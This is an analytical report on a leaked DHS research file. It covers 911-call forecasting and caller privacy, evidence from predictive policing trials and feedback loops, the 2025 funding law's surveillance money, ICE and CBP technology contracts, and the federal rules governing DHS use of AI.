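The simplest way to turn a heat map of past calls into a forecast is to average the number of calls from the same area at the same hour and day of the week in earlier months, then adjust for things like weather and holidays.

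Such forecasts work much better for large areas than for small ones. If calls are independent and λ of them are expected from a place in an hour, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). A neighborhood with 0.6 expected calls has a 45 percent chance of at least one. A single block might have 0.01 expected calls, so even a perfect estimate would give a 99 percent chance of no calls there. A citywide forecast of 100 calls in the next hour will usually be right to within about 20 percent, but nobody can tell which blocks the calls will come from.

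"Incident prediction" can also mean the more modest task of detecting an incident that has already begun. *Predicting Mass Casualty Events from 911 Data Streams* describes a system that Vanhook, Kim and Damte built as a student project at the University of California, San Diego. The system monitors calls as they come in. It uses a clustering method called DBSCAN, which groups calls that have enough neighbors close by and treats isolated ones as noise. A sudden dense group suggests a major incident. Despite the paper's title, the system doesn't forecast events, because people call about them only after they start. It could still save lives if it helped the center recognize a mass shooting a few minutes sooner.

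### How a record can identify a caller

Deleting names and phone numbers doesn't make 911 data anonymous, because an exact location is often a home address. Rounding the location can still leave so few calls in an area that one can be identified. Americans make about 240 million 911 calls a year, or about 0.7 per person. In a neighborhood with 3,000 residents per square kilometer, a square 100 meters on each side has about 30 residents, who would make about 21 calls a year, or one every 17 days. A neighbor who saw an ambulance in the street last Tuesday could probably find the matching record and learn, for example, that the call was for an overdose.

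In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues studied phone records for 1.5 million people, with location known only to the nearest antenna and time only to the hour. They found that four combinations of place and time were enough to single out 95 percent of the people. Most people don't call 911 four times, so the result doesn't transfer directly. It would apply to frequent callers if the platform replaced each phone number with a permanent code, as developers often do to remove duplicates. Frequent callers include people with chronic illnesses and victims of repeated domestic violence.

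The platform could protect callers by recording the location of each call only as a large area and the time only as a block of several hours, and by hiding any count below, say, ten. These limits would only slightly reduce the accuracy of a forecast of how many ambulances a county needs, but would make a map for sending patrol cars to particular corners useless. The precision of the stored locations would therefore be a good clue to what DHS wants the platform for.

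### Ambulances or patrols

The case for forecasting is strongest for staffing. Suppose a center expects 90 calls in an hour, each taking two minutes on average. That is three hours of work, so three call-takers would have no slack. By the standard formula for telephone queues, about half of callers would have to wait with four people on duty, and about one in ten with six. A supervisor who knows on Monday that Friday night will be busy can schedule the two extra people. Ambulance services can also use forecasts to park vehicles near the places where they expect calls. If the forecast is wrong, a call-taker has little to do or an ambulance has farther to drive.

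Police use the same records for their own staffing. RTI International, a research institute, released a free tool that analyzes 911 calls so that police leaders can check whether officers are on duty where and when people need them. This mainly helps police respond to calls. If police instead send officers to a place before anyone has called, because software predicts a crime there, a wrong forecast may lead the officers to stop and question people who have done nothing.

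Call records can also help investigators look for suspects. The National Institute of Justice's *Identifying Potential Terrorist Behavior Using 911 Calls* describes how researchers put 1.3 million call records into one searchable database. Filtering by call type left 100,000 records, and searching those for words related to surveillance (presumably people watching a possible target) left 850, few enough for people to read. The researchers then sorted these by date, time, location and activity to find clusters. A national database with transcripts would make the same search possible across the whole country, and an agency could change the keywords to find something else.

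The public description of DHS251-002 supports the staffing and emergency-response use, since it concerns the centers that answer calls and the nearest parallel is a database for fire departments. The leaked description of heat maps and incident trends fits either that use or policing. Nothing in the published accounts involves directing police, so "predictive policing" is a fair warning about what the platform could become but goes too far as a description of the project. DHS has a policy against improper large-scale monitoring of individuals, although a map of incidents might not count as such monitoring.

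### What trials of predictive policing found

The best evidence on whether the platform would work for directing patrols comes from trials that are more than a decade old and tested simpler software than a company would build today.

The most favorable result comes from Los Angeles. Between 2011 and 2013, Mohler and colleagues ran a trial in three divisions of the city's police department. Each day, they chose at random whether officers would receive maps from a crime analyst or from an algorithm. Either way, the maps marked 20 boxes, each about 500 feet on a side. The algorithm borrowed its mathematics from earthquake research, where one tremor makes others nearby more likely for a while:

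expected crime rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is a place's usual crime rate, and each past crime, at time tᵢ, adds a temporary increase. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω sets how quickly the increase fades. The model suits burglary because burglars often return to a street where they have succeeded.

In Los Angeles and in a similar trial in Kent, England, 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime occurred in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts'. The researchers also estimated that patrols in the algorithm's boxes in Los Angeles cut crime by 7.4 percent, or about four crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had 58. This estimate is less convincing than the accuracy result because it relates crime to the time officers spent in the boxes, and officers chose how long to spend there. Several of the researchers also had a financial interest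 in PredPol, the company that sold the algorithm.

In a 2012 trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood of the research organization RAND helped compare police districts that used a predictive model with similar districts that used ordinary hot spot maps. The model used data that included 911 calls about disorderly conduct to estimate the risk of property crime in small square areas, so it was closer to the leaked platform than PredPol was. After 29 weeks, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in property crime. Only a few districts took part, and commanders didn't follow the plan consistently, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

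Philadelphia's results were more hopeful but hard to interpret. Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly assigned the city's police districts to one of several kinds of patrol or to a control group. Marked cars in the predicted squares were associated with 31 percent less property crime, but the squares had so little crime to begin with that the result wasn't statistically significant. Unmarked cars made no meaningful difference, so if the effect of marked cars was real, it probably came from police being visible.

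In 2023 the Markup, a news site that investigates technology, checked 23,631 predictions that software from PredPol (by then called Geolitica) had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100, or under half a percent, matched a later report of the predicted type of crime. The rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 percent for burglaries. The Markup used only predictions for places that police had not patrolled, so officers can't have deterred the crimes.

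Despite these numbers, the software may have done better than random guessing. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 670 of the company's boxes. If it had 200 burglaries a year (an assumed figure), a box chosen at random would have about a 0.04 percent chance of one during a 12-hour shift. The software would then have been more than twice as good as chance, though it was still wrong 999 times out of 1,000. The company's claim of beating existing methods and the Markup's finding of near-total failure can therefore both be true, though the second matters more to a patrol officer. A Plainfield police captain told the Markup that the department had hardly used the software, if at all.

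Many cities had given up on such tools by then. In 2019 the Los Angeles police department's inspector general could not determine whether PredPol had reduced crime, and the department dropped it in April 2020, citing the budget. Santa Cruz, California, an early customer, banned predictive policing two months later. Oakland and New Orleans also banned it. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, took over some of its staff and patents.

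More recent findings mostly concern how widely police use prediction. Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that 32 UK police forces had used tools to predict where crime would occur. In August 2025, the British government announced a national map of where crime is likely to happen, with prototypes due by April 2026. The map combines data from many local agencies, so it resembles the leaked platform more closely than PredPol's products did, but the announcement doesn't show that it works. Better AI could extract more information from each call, but the rarity of crime on any one block would still limit its predictions.

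### The feedback loop

A more fundamental objection is that police may create the data that sends them back to the same places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) explains the problem with an urn of colored balls, with one color for each neighborhood. Every day, the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the matching neighborhood. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same color.

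Suppose neighborhood A has twice as much crime as B, so a patrol has a 60 percent chance of finding a crime in A and a 30 percent chance in B. If patrols are to follow crime, A should get two-thirds of them. The urn starts with ten balls for each neighborhood, and the table shows roughly what happens on average.

| Patrols so far | Balls for A | Balls for B | Share of patrols going to A |
|---|---|---|---|
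| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 83 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 350 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 1,950 | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |

After 83 patrols, the urn holds two balls for A for every one for B, which matches the difference in crime. But the police now visit A twice as often as B, and each visit is twice as likely to turn up a crime, so they add four balls for A for every one for B. A's share of the balls keeps growing toward 100 percent, although crime in the two neighborhoods has not changed.

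When the neighborhoods have equal crime, A's long-run share depends on chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each color and every patrol finds a crime, that share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

Ensign and colleagues also suggest a remedy: ignoring some of the crimes found in the places police visit most. If police count each crime they find in A with a probability equal to B's share of the urn, and each crime in B with a probability equal to A's share, this offsets the extra visits and the urn settles at two-thirds.

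The urn is a simplification, because real departments don't choose patrols by lottery and patrols may prevent crime as well as find it. The feedback loop matters most for offenses that police discover themselves, such as drug possession. In 2016, Lum and Isaac ran a published version of PredPol's algorithm on drug crimes recorded in Oakland. It would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

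### When residents make the calls

911 calls should be much less prone to this problem because residents make them whether or not a patrol is nearby. If people in A report two crimes for each one reported in B, and the data include only residents' calls, A's share of the recorded crimes settles at two-thirds wherever the police patrol. PredPol's makers argued similarly that their software relied on crimes reported by victims and left out drug offenses.

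The protection disappears gradually as police-generated records enter the data, and CAD systems contain many of these records. Suppose that residents report three crimes a day, two in A and one in B, while five daily patrols find crimes at the same rates as before. A's share then settles at about 76 percent, which is too high, but it doesn't keep rising to 100. Ensign and colleagues likewise concluded that reports from residents weaken the loop but don't remove it. A developer could avoid most of this problem by excluding every record that an officer initiated, if each center marks them reliably.

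Outcome codes can create a less obvious feedback loop. A developer might train the software only on calls that officers confirmed, to exclude fireworks and other false alarms. But whether officers confirm a call may depend on how quickly they arrive and how hard they look, and both can depend on where the software has sent them.

Even a clean set of calls shows only what people choose to report. Suppose one neighborhood has 100 robberies and victims report 20 percent of them, while another has 60 and victims report 40 percent. The second neighborhood has 24 reports and the first has 20, so the safer neighborhood looks more dangerous. National surveys in the United States find that victims report fewer than half of violent crimes and about 30 percent of property crimes, so reporting rates could differ widely between places.

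In *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested how uneven crime reporting affects predictions. They simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey that asked residents of each district whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had reported it. They then removed the unreported crimes and gave the rest to a common type of prediction model. Compared with the true pattern of crime, the predicted hot spots shifted from districts with high crime but low reporting to districts where people reported more. Some places would therefore get too many patrols and others too few, even without a feedback loop.

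The crimes were simulated and Bogotá is not an American city, so the size of the effect there can't be used to estimate the effect on a US platform. The direction of the effect is hard to dispute, though, and which incidents get reported to 911 would vary more across the country than within a single city. For example, some places take noise complaints on 911, while others use a separate number. Calls also reflect callers' prejudices, since a resident can report a Black teenager as "suspicious" when he is only walking home. A system that predicts such a call is accurate as a forecast of calls but not of crime. These problems matter little for staffing, because someone has to answer the calls regardless.

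Reporting also depends on whether people trust whoever receives the information. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk estimated in 2016 that Milwaukee residents made about 22,200 fewer 911 calls in the year after news broke that police officers had beaten Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man. Zoorob disputed the finding in a 2020 reanalysis, so the number may be much too high. But the concern is especially relevant to DHS because ICE is part of it. If immigrants believed that calling 911 put their address into a DHS database, some would stop calling, and the platform would record fewer incidents even though neighborhoods were no safer.

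## The 2025 funding law and what DHS buys with it

Some coverage of the leak mentioned the research projects alongside the much larger $165 billion in new funding for DHS. Congress approved that funding after DHS had made the 2025 awards, and most of it is for detention, border barriers and ships.

The money comes from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package that Trump signed on July 4, 2025. Republicans passed it through reconciliation, a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate. The law gave DHS $191.02 billion on top of its ordinary budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the FY2026 DHS Budget Request* (2025), and DHS generally has until September 30, 2029 to commit the money.

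### Where the $165 billion figure comes from

The bill the House first passed in May 2025 gave six DHS agencies $165.59 billion and the department's secretary another $12.6 billion to distribute. The final version gave the same agencies $168.96 billion and the secretary $22.06 billion. The $165 billion figure therefore most likely comes from the House bill and leaves out the secretary's money. Trump and congressional Republicans were still using it the week after he signed the law, according to The Dispatch, and Straight Arrow News' *Trump gets $165 billion for immigration enforcement, here's what it will fund* repeated it. The Congressional Research Service gives the House total, $178 billion, in its summary and the final total further down.

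The American Immigration Council (2025) gives a third figure, $170.7 billion, for immigration and border enforcement, including money for the Defense Department. This is less than the DHS total, so it must leave out some DHS money, presumably most of the Coast Guard's.

These sums are multiyear totals, although some accounts describe the $165 billion as annual. Spread evenly over five fiscal years, $191 billion is about $38 billion a year, so treating $165 billion as a yearly budget overstates the law's contribution more than fourfold. For comparison, DHS's regular budget for fiscal year 2025 was about $65 billion after fees and disaster money.

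| Part of DHS | Amount | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | $74.85 billion | $45 billion for detention, the rest for staff, deportations and equipment |
| CBP | $64.73 billion | $46.55 billion for the border wall and related infrastructure |
| Coast Guard | $24.59 billion | Ships, aircraft and bases |
| Office of the Secretary | $22.06 billion | Mostly repaying states and DHS itself for border costs |
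| Disaster agency (FEMA) | $2.88 billion | Grants, including security for the World Cup and the Olympics |
| Secret Service and training centers | $1.92 billion | Staff, training and facilities |

ICE's share of the funding is more than seven times its regular 2025 budget. TSA, which would run the airport system described in the leak, has no share of its own. Neither does the Science and Technology Directorate, which funded the research.

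### The money for surveillance

The clearest surveillance funding is section 90004, which gives CBP $6.168 billion, about 3 percent of the DHS total. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025) reproduces the text. CBP may use the money for inspection scanners with AI, border surveillance, aircraft, and the biometric entry and exit system, which checks travelers' identities as they enter and leave the country. Congress did not set a separate amount for any of these, including biometrics.

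CBP itself decided how to divide the money. *DHS-Related Provisions in Public Law 119-21 (the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act")* (Underwood, 2025) lists its plans, which include $2.65 billion for surveillance equipment, $988 million for scanners and $613 million for biometric entry and exit. About half of the surveillance money would buy towers that monitor the border with cameras and other sensors.

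The law permits AI in those towers and, along the land borders, requires them to work autonomously. Under section 90004, CBP can't spend the money on towers there unless it has tested them and accepted that they do. They must be able to detect, identify, classify and track things in real time, and adjust without continuous human control. This rules out towers that need a person to watch the screen as well as untested autonomous ones, though AGORA and Underwood both summarize it only as a restriction on the untested ones.

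Other parts of the law leave much more to the department's discretion. *H.R. 1* gives the secretary $2.055 billion for 12 purposes, among them hiring, deportation flights, information technology, and taking fingerprints and DNA from people who enter without a valid visa, including children. ICE's $29.85 billion for operations also covers information technology. According to Underwood's tables, the agency plans to spend $700 million on it by the end of fiscal year 2027, which could pay for anything from laptops to a face recognition system.

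Congress provided $10 billion in one of the broader accounts to repay the costs of safeguarding the borders, but DHS used it to pay 68,000 law enforcement officers and Coast Guard members during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025. Final spending on surveillance could therefore be well above or below the amounts in the early plans.

Most of ICE's money was still uncommitted a year later. Senate Budget Committee staff calculated from public monthly budget reports that, by the end of June 2026, ICE had committed only about $14 billion of its $75 billion and CBP about $38 billion of its $65 billion (*ICE, CBP Now Sitting on $152 Billion After Republican Funding Bills*, 2026). The committee's senior Democrat published the figures to criticize the spending, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

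The Secure America Act, which became law on June 10, 2026, provides another $69.5 billion through 2029. According to Biometric Update's *Congress opens $69.5 billion pipeline for border tech, biometric expansion*, it includes $3.45 billion for border technology and screening, which can again be spent on biometric entry and exit, though the law sets no separate amount for that.

### Could the law have paid for the leaked projects?

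The 2025 law did not fund the feasibility studies from solicitation 25.1 or the hundreds of older awards in the leaked file. DHS awarded the studies in May, about seven weeks before Trump signed the law, using SBIR money from its existing research budget.

DHS could have made a few awards after the law passed. It had almost three months to make new SBIR awards before that program lapsed, and the research office's other programs could have continued into 2026. But the law set aside nothing for the office or its parent directorate. For fiscal year 2026, DHS requested $432 million for research and development across the department, about 0.2% of what the law provided.

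The law could matter more if an agency wants to buy a finished product. The new accounts can pay for Phase III contracts, so an agency could buy a prototype from the leaked research in quantity without a new competition, if the product fits the account's purpose.

The phone scanner fits best, since ICE can spend its operations money on technology for arrests and deportations. The airport system is harder to place. CBP could use a version to screen international travelers, but the technology account covers people entering or leaving the country, and most passengers at TSA checkpoints are on domestic trips. The closest match for the 911 platform is a line in the secretary's account for state and local work on "crime and public safety threats". DHS would have to read that line broadly to cover a national database of emergency calls.

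The schedule is also tight. If Phase II awards are made around the start of 2027 and last two to three years, the prototypes will be ready between early 2029 and early 2030. Agencies can make new commitments with the money only until September 2029. An agency could still use it by buying before the prototype is finished or by skipping Phase II.

The law can also help indirectly, by covering costs that the regular budget would otherwise have met and so leaving Congress and DHS more room to fund other things. The White House planned the law and the regular budget together, and its 2026 outline for DHS counted $43.8 billion from the reconciliation bill before Congress had passed it. The law might therefore have helped fund a contract paid from the regular budget, though nobody could prove this from the contract record.

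### The scale of the purchases

The table compares the leaked research with some of the larger purchases. The last column shows each amount divided by the maximum for a 2025 feasibility study.

| Award or purchase | Amount | Number of Phase I awards |
|---|---|---|
| One Phase I award, 2025 | Up to $175,000 | 1 |
| ICE iris scanners, 2026 | $25 million | 140 |
| Palantir's ImmigrationOS for ICE, 2025 | $30 million | 170 |
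| Thomson Reuters monitoring service for ICE, 2026 | $125 million | 710 |
| All awards in the leaked file, over about two decades | $845 million | 4,800 |
| Palantir agreement for all of DHS, 2026 | Up to $1 billion | 5,700 |

The last amount is a ceiling that DHS may never reach, and the $845 million may also include ceilings, so these amounts are not directly comparable. Even so, a single monitoring contract is worth about as much as seven years of the department's SBIR program.

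### Palantir

Palantir, a data analysis company, sells software that brings separate databases together. ICE's investigative case management system runs on this software and links a person's immigration history, employment, biometrics, location data, finances and license plate, according to the *Purge Palantir Fact Sheet* (2026) from AFSC, a Quaker organization that campaigns against the company. An agent can use a plate number to find a car's owner, then the owner's address and employer. The system's weak point is matching records to the right person. If the software attaches one person's record to somebody else with the same name, the error will appear in every later search.

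In April 2025 ICE hired Palantir to build ImmigrationOS for $30 million, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Palantir awarded $30 million to build ImmigrationOS surveillance platform for ICE*. ICE wanted the platform to help choose whom to deport and to track who had left the country. The contract predates the funding law, as does most of Palantir's 15-year relationship with ICE.

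The billion-dollar deal, a blanket purchase agreement, followed on February 12, 2026. It fixes prices and terms in advance but doesn't itself buy anything. Its entry in the federal contract database, FPDS (2026), shows a ceiling of $1 billion, an initial commitment of $0 and a last ordering date in February 2031. Agencies across DHS can place orders without a new competition each time, according to SiliconANGLE's *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B to deploy AI* (2026).

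The database lists the agreement as fully competed, apparently because it builds on a general supply contract. But the same entry cites "only one source" and records a single offer.

ICE soon used it to order a modernization of the case system for the branch that carries out deportations. Federal spending data list the order at about $86.3 million as of April 30, 2026. That equals almost a third of the $287 million in ICE contracts that AFSC had counted for the company since 2011.

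Another Palantir tool, an app called Elite, shows agents where to look. Jesse Franzblau of the National Immigrant Justice Center described it in July 2026 at an unofficial hearing held by progressive House Democrats, in a statement published with Shah's (2026) in *Witness Testimony*. Citing officers' testimony in an Oregon court case, Franzblau said officers use the app like Google Maps to see how many people with an "immigration nexus" are thought to be in an area. Any past contact with immigration officials might count as a nexus, so people on the map aren't necessarily deportable.

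### Phones, license plates and data brokers

ICE and CBP signed 13 contracts in 2025 for tools to break into phones, from companies such as Cellebrite and Magnet Forensics, according to #NoTechForICE's *ICE's Top 10 Surveillance Technologies* (2026). Agents need the phone in hand to connect it to the tool, which gets past the passcode and copies messages, photos, call logs, location history and sometimes deleted files.

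Spyware infects a phone remotely, without physical access, and reads messages on the device, where they are no longer encrypted. The owner may never notice. ICE signed a $2 million contract for spyware from the company Paragon in September 2024, but the Biden administration paused it. The Trump administration changed the policy, and ICE gained access to the spyware on August 30, 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The contract predated the 2025 funding law and was small enough that ICE hardly needed the law's money for it.

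License plate readers photograph passing cars, read the plates and store each one with a time and place. A few sightings can show where a driver lives, works and worships. ICE has paid for access to privately collected plate records since 2018, but it can also get some records without paying. Flock Safety has cameras in more than 5,000 communities, and #NoTechForICE reports that local police have run thousands of searches of Flock's data for ICE, which has no contract with the company. These searches would not appear in a count of federal contracts.

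Data brokers collect personal information from public records and commercial sources and sell access to it. The largest recent data broker deal is the Thomson Reuters contract in the table. It will let ICE continuously monitor up to a million people, according to *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, September 2026). In its earlier market research, ICE asked for court and property records, social media posts, and travel and location data. It said it wanted to identify likely crime and fraud before they happen.

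This system is much closer to predictive policing than the 911 project is, because it makes predictions about named people and ICE has bought it as a working service. It also shares a limitation with airport alerts, because the events it tries to predict are rare. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the one million people it monitored, 10,000 people would come under suspicion.

The monitoring predates the 2025 law. From September 2020 to March 2025, the defense company CACI ran a service for ICE with the same capacity, a million people, for about $106 million. That program began in Trump's first term and continued through Biden's, so the law at most helped pay for its successor.

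In October 2026 ICE proposed a telecommunications analysis system that would use AI to search billions of records and combine live wiretaps, phone locations, email and financial data, according to a summary republished in *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* (Isenberg, 2026). Investigators already obtain such data separately, so the main change would be searching it all at once. If a suspect called an unknown number, for example, the software could look for other phones that were repeatedly in the same place, or for payments between the two people. The search could also return relatives, neighbors and coworkers, who spend time near the suspect or exchange money with them for ordinary reasons. So far ICE has only given notice that it intends to buy the system.

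ICE says only one company can build the telecommunications system. It made the same argument for its iris scanners, and Palantir and Thomson Reuters each won with the only offer submitted. More than 50 companies had responded to ICE's early research for the Thomson Reuters contract. ICE then changed the requirements, announced a no-bid deal in July, withdrew it in August after industry complaints, and still received only one offer. These purchases faced little or no competition, though they were much larger than the research awards in the leak, which were awarded competitively.

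### How much DHS spends on surveillance

DHS doesn't publish a total for its surveillance spending, so outside groups have tried to add it up. The best-known count is #NoTechForICE's *The Tech Behind ICE*, a report by Mijente, Just Futures Law and the Surveillance Resistance Lab. It found that ICE and CBP contracts with 11 technology firms came to more than $310 million in 2025 and $513 million in 2026, according to Akram-Boshar (2026), in *New Report Growing Partnership Between Surveillance Tech and ICE*. The 2026 figure can't cover the whole year, because the report came out that June.

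All three groups oppose the department's surveillance. Tania Unzueta, Mijente's political director, told the July hearing that Congress must "defund the agencies" behind it.

The groups' totals are still plausible against other counts. The Financial Times found that Palantir alone had received more than $81 million from ICE in about a year, according to Democracy Now!'s *Private Companies Reaped $22B in Contracts with ICE & CBP Last Year* (2026). That would be about a quarter of the groups' total for 2025, and Palantir's $86.3 million order would be about a sixth of their 2026 figure. *All the Ways Big Tech Fuels ICE and CBP*, a separate WIRED analysis by Haskins, found at least $515 million in spending on products from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Palantir over a few years. It covers different companies and years, so it supports the general scale but not the exact totals.

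Some of the campaigners' other numbers are weaker. Unzueta put Palantir's federal contracts since 2025 at more than $1.8 billion, but more than half of that is the DHS agreement, counted at its maximum value. Akram-Boshar writes of a billion-dollar research incubator at DHS, but the leaked awards come close to that amount only when added up over two decades.

Surveillance is also a small part of what the two agencies buy. The Financial Times counted $22 billion in ICE and CBP contracts over the year, so the 11 firms' $310 million would be about 1.4 percent. One builder of the border wall received more than $6 billion. But cost is a poor guide to the effect on privacy, because software that searches existing records is far cheaper than a wall and can affect many more people.

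### The case for the spending and against it

When Congress passed the law, ICE (2025) said the money would help officers make the country safer by "identifying, arresting and removing criminal aliens". CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, told the House Homeland Security Committee in February 2026 that the agency was modernizing border infrastructure, adding advanced technology and enlarging its workforce.

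These reasons fit some purchases well. A scanner that finds fentanyl in a truck does what Congress asked for, and a tower in the desert mostly detects people crossing the border. Phone extraction is also a standard tool in child abuse cases, for which the 2026 law provides extra investigators and forensic analysts. The general reasons are a much weaker justification for monitoring a million people for signs of future crime. When Wilkinson asked about safeguards against abuse of that system, DHS declined to discuss "law enforcement sensitive methods".

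Critics object most often to how much Congress let the department decide. The complaint isn't confined to opponents of deportation. The Dispatch, a conservative publication, reported that experts found overlaps, vague wording and a lack of accountability measures in the 2025 law. Shah told the July hearing that the money was letting the department's use of AI outpace oversight, and asked for limits on no-bid and redacted contracts. The series of contracts that drew only one offer supports those limits more strongly than it supports defunding the agencies, which would also end their work on drugs and child abuse.

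The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued that the additional money in 2026 was unnecessary because so much from the previous year remained unspent. Lawmakers who dislike a program can normally threaten to cut its next annual budget. But at the end of June 2026, ICE had almost $100 billion uncommitted from the two laws, about ten times its regular budget for 2025, so such a cut might make little difference before 2029. Congress could still forbid particular purchases, as it did with the towers.

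## The rules that apply, and where they fall short

Congress wrote the testing requirement for border towers into the 2025 funding law, but most AI at DHS is subject only to general rules. Many of these come from the executive branch, which can waive or rewrite them. The most important come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them on April 3, 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21.

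A project comes under different rules as it moves from research to daily use.

| Stage | Main rule | What DHS must do |
|---|---|---|
| Research award | Terms of the solicitation | Hold the company to any privacy requirements in the topic |
| Collection of personal data | E-Government Act of 2002 | Assess the privacy risks first |
| Development | AI inventory rules | List the project, unless it is exempt research |
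| Pilot | M-25-21 | Certify the pilot and apply safeguards where practicable |
| Full use | M-25-21 and the DHS AI directive | Complete the safeguards for high-impact tools and obey the department's own bans |

### Privacy checks on research

Few privacy rules apply when DHS makes an award. DHS asked for privacy safeguards in the topic for the phone adapter, but it doesn't score privacy separately when it picks winners. If a company tests its product on people, federal rules on human-subjects research generally require an ethics board's approval and the volunteers' consent, though some studies are exempt, including some that observe public behavior. Those rules don't cover what DHS does with the product later.

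The E-Government Act requires an agency to complete a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys a system that collects information about identifiable people. In the assessment, the agency explains what the system collects and why, who can see the data and how long the agency keeps it. DHS staff first fill in a shorter form, a privacy threshold analysis, to decide whether the system needs a full assessment. DHS would probably need one for a 911 prototype that it ran on real callers' records, but probably not for a feasibility study that uses simulated passengers.

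DHS has sometimes deployed tools before assessing them. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) cites internal records that advocacy groups obtained through a public-records lawsuit. According to those records, the immigration benefits agency's tool for flagging suspicious asylum applications was expanded nationwide before officials had approved its assessment. In a coalition letter, EPIC (2025) argues that ICE never assessed Mobile Fortify specifically, although the threshold analysis had found that an assessment was required.

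The law is also hard to enforce. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that EPIC could not sue over missing assessments for the census, because neither the group nor its members had suffered the kind of harm required to sue. Even agencies that want to comply may struggle with timing. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) found that agencies and vendors have trouble working out when in a purchase to assess an AI system's risks.

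### Whether a feasibility study belongs in the inventory

DHS probably has to include a Phase I project that develops AI in its AI use case inventory, but it has an argument for leaving the project out, and a short project can go unlisted anyway.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to list AI that is still in development or acquisition. Like M-25-21, it exempts basic and applied research unless the purpose is to develop particular AI applications for the agency's use. DHS could argue that a five-month Phase I study is applied research, since it closely fits OMB's definition of work to find the means of meeting a specific practical aim. But DHS chooses its topics to meet its agencies' needs, and companies must explain how the product would reach users, so the exception seems to apply. OMB also tells agencies to list a use if they are unsure.

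On this reading, the passenger tool and the 911 platform belonged in the inventory while companies were working on them, assuming both used AI. The adapter cable needs no AI, so it didn't belong there.

But agencies only have to compile the inventory once a year. The studies from solicitation 25.1 probably ran from about May to October 2025, and the 2025 inventory was not due at OMB until December 22. DHS updated its previous inventory in July, while the studies were under way, but OMB encourages such updates and doesn't require them. By December, a finished study with no Phase II contract was arguably no longer in development. A Phase I project can therefore start and finish without appearing in the inventory, even if everyone follows the rules. The SBIR award database may be the only public record of it.

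Agencies can also remove entries from the public version if publishing them would conflict with the law, for example by revealing protected law enforcement methods, but OMB doesn't accept embarrassment as a reason. An audit by DHS's inspector general found 66 AI uses that the department had kept off the public list without formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The records Mackler describes show a similar gap, with about 42 AI tools at ICE in May 2024 and only 23 in the public inventory.

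### Safeguards for high-impact AI

M-25-21 sets its strictest requirements for high-impact AI. Before using such a tool, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, and someone at the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the tool for harm, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and appeal, and the public must be able to give feedback. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put these safeguards in place or stop using the tool.

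Vought's memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Biometric identification by law enforcement is on the list, so a face or fingerprint scanner for agents would qualify. A 911 platform would qualify if police used it to forecast crime, but probably not if it only forecast how many call-takers a center needs.

The airport tool is harder to classify. The list covers tracking people's physical location, but only "in law enforcement contexts", and TSA screeners are not police. It also covers biometric searches in public places, but following a passenger by their green jacket doesn't use biometrics in the usual sense. DHS could still find the tool high-impact under the general definition, which includes significant effects on privacy and civil liberties. But the presumption might not apply, in which case DHS wouldn't have to explain a decision that the tool is not high-impact.

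Two exceptions weaken the safeguards. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. People should be able to opt out of a pilot "when possible", but this is unlikely to help anyone stopped by an immigration agent. The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system if applying it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. A waiver requires a written risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days, yearly renewal and normally a public summary.

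The memorandum, M-25-21, also creates no rights for the public, so someone detained after a false match can't use it to sue ICE for never finishing its impact assessment.

### The inventories of January and July 2026

DHS published its 2025 inventory on January 28, 2026, about a month before the leak. It listed more than 200 active AI uses, nearly 37 percent more than in July 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, rounds the increase to almost 40 percent and counts 238 entries, which probably include retired systems. CBP had 83 entries and ICE had 51, together more than half the total, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

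| Label | Active uses | All entries |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 51 | 55 |
| Presumed high-impact, but DHS decided otherwise | 46 | 49 |
| Not high-impact | 108 | 134 |
| Total | 205 | 238 |

DHS therefore exempted almost half of the 97 active uses that were either high-impact or presumed to be.

Hendrix also found that the risk management fields were more than 80 percent empty. Most of the blanks follow from the rules, because OMB requires those fields only for high-impact tools in full use, and 77 percent of the entries had one of the other two labels. The public therefore learns much less about a tool if DHS decides it is not high-impact.

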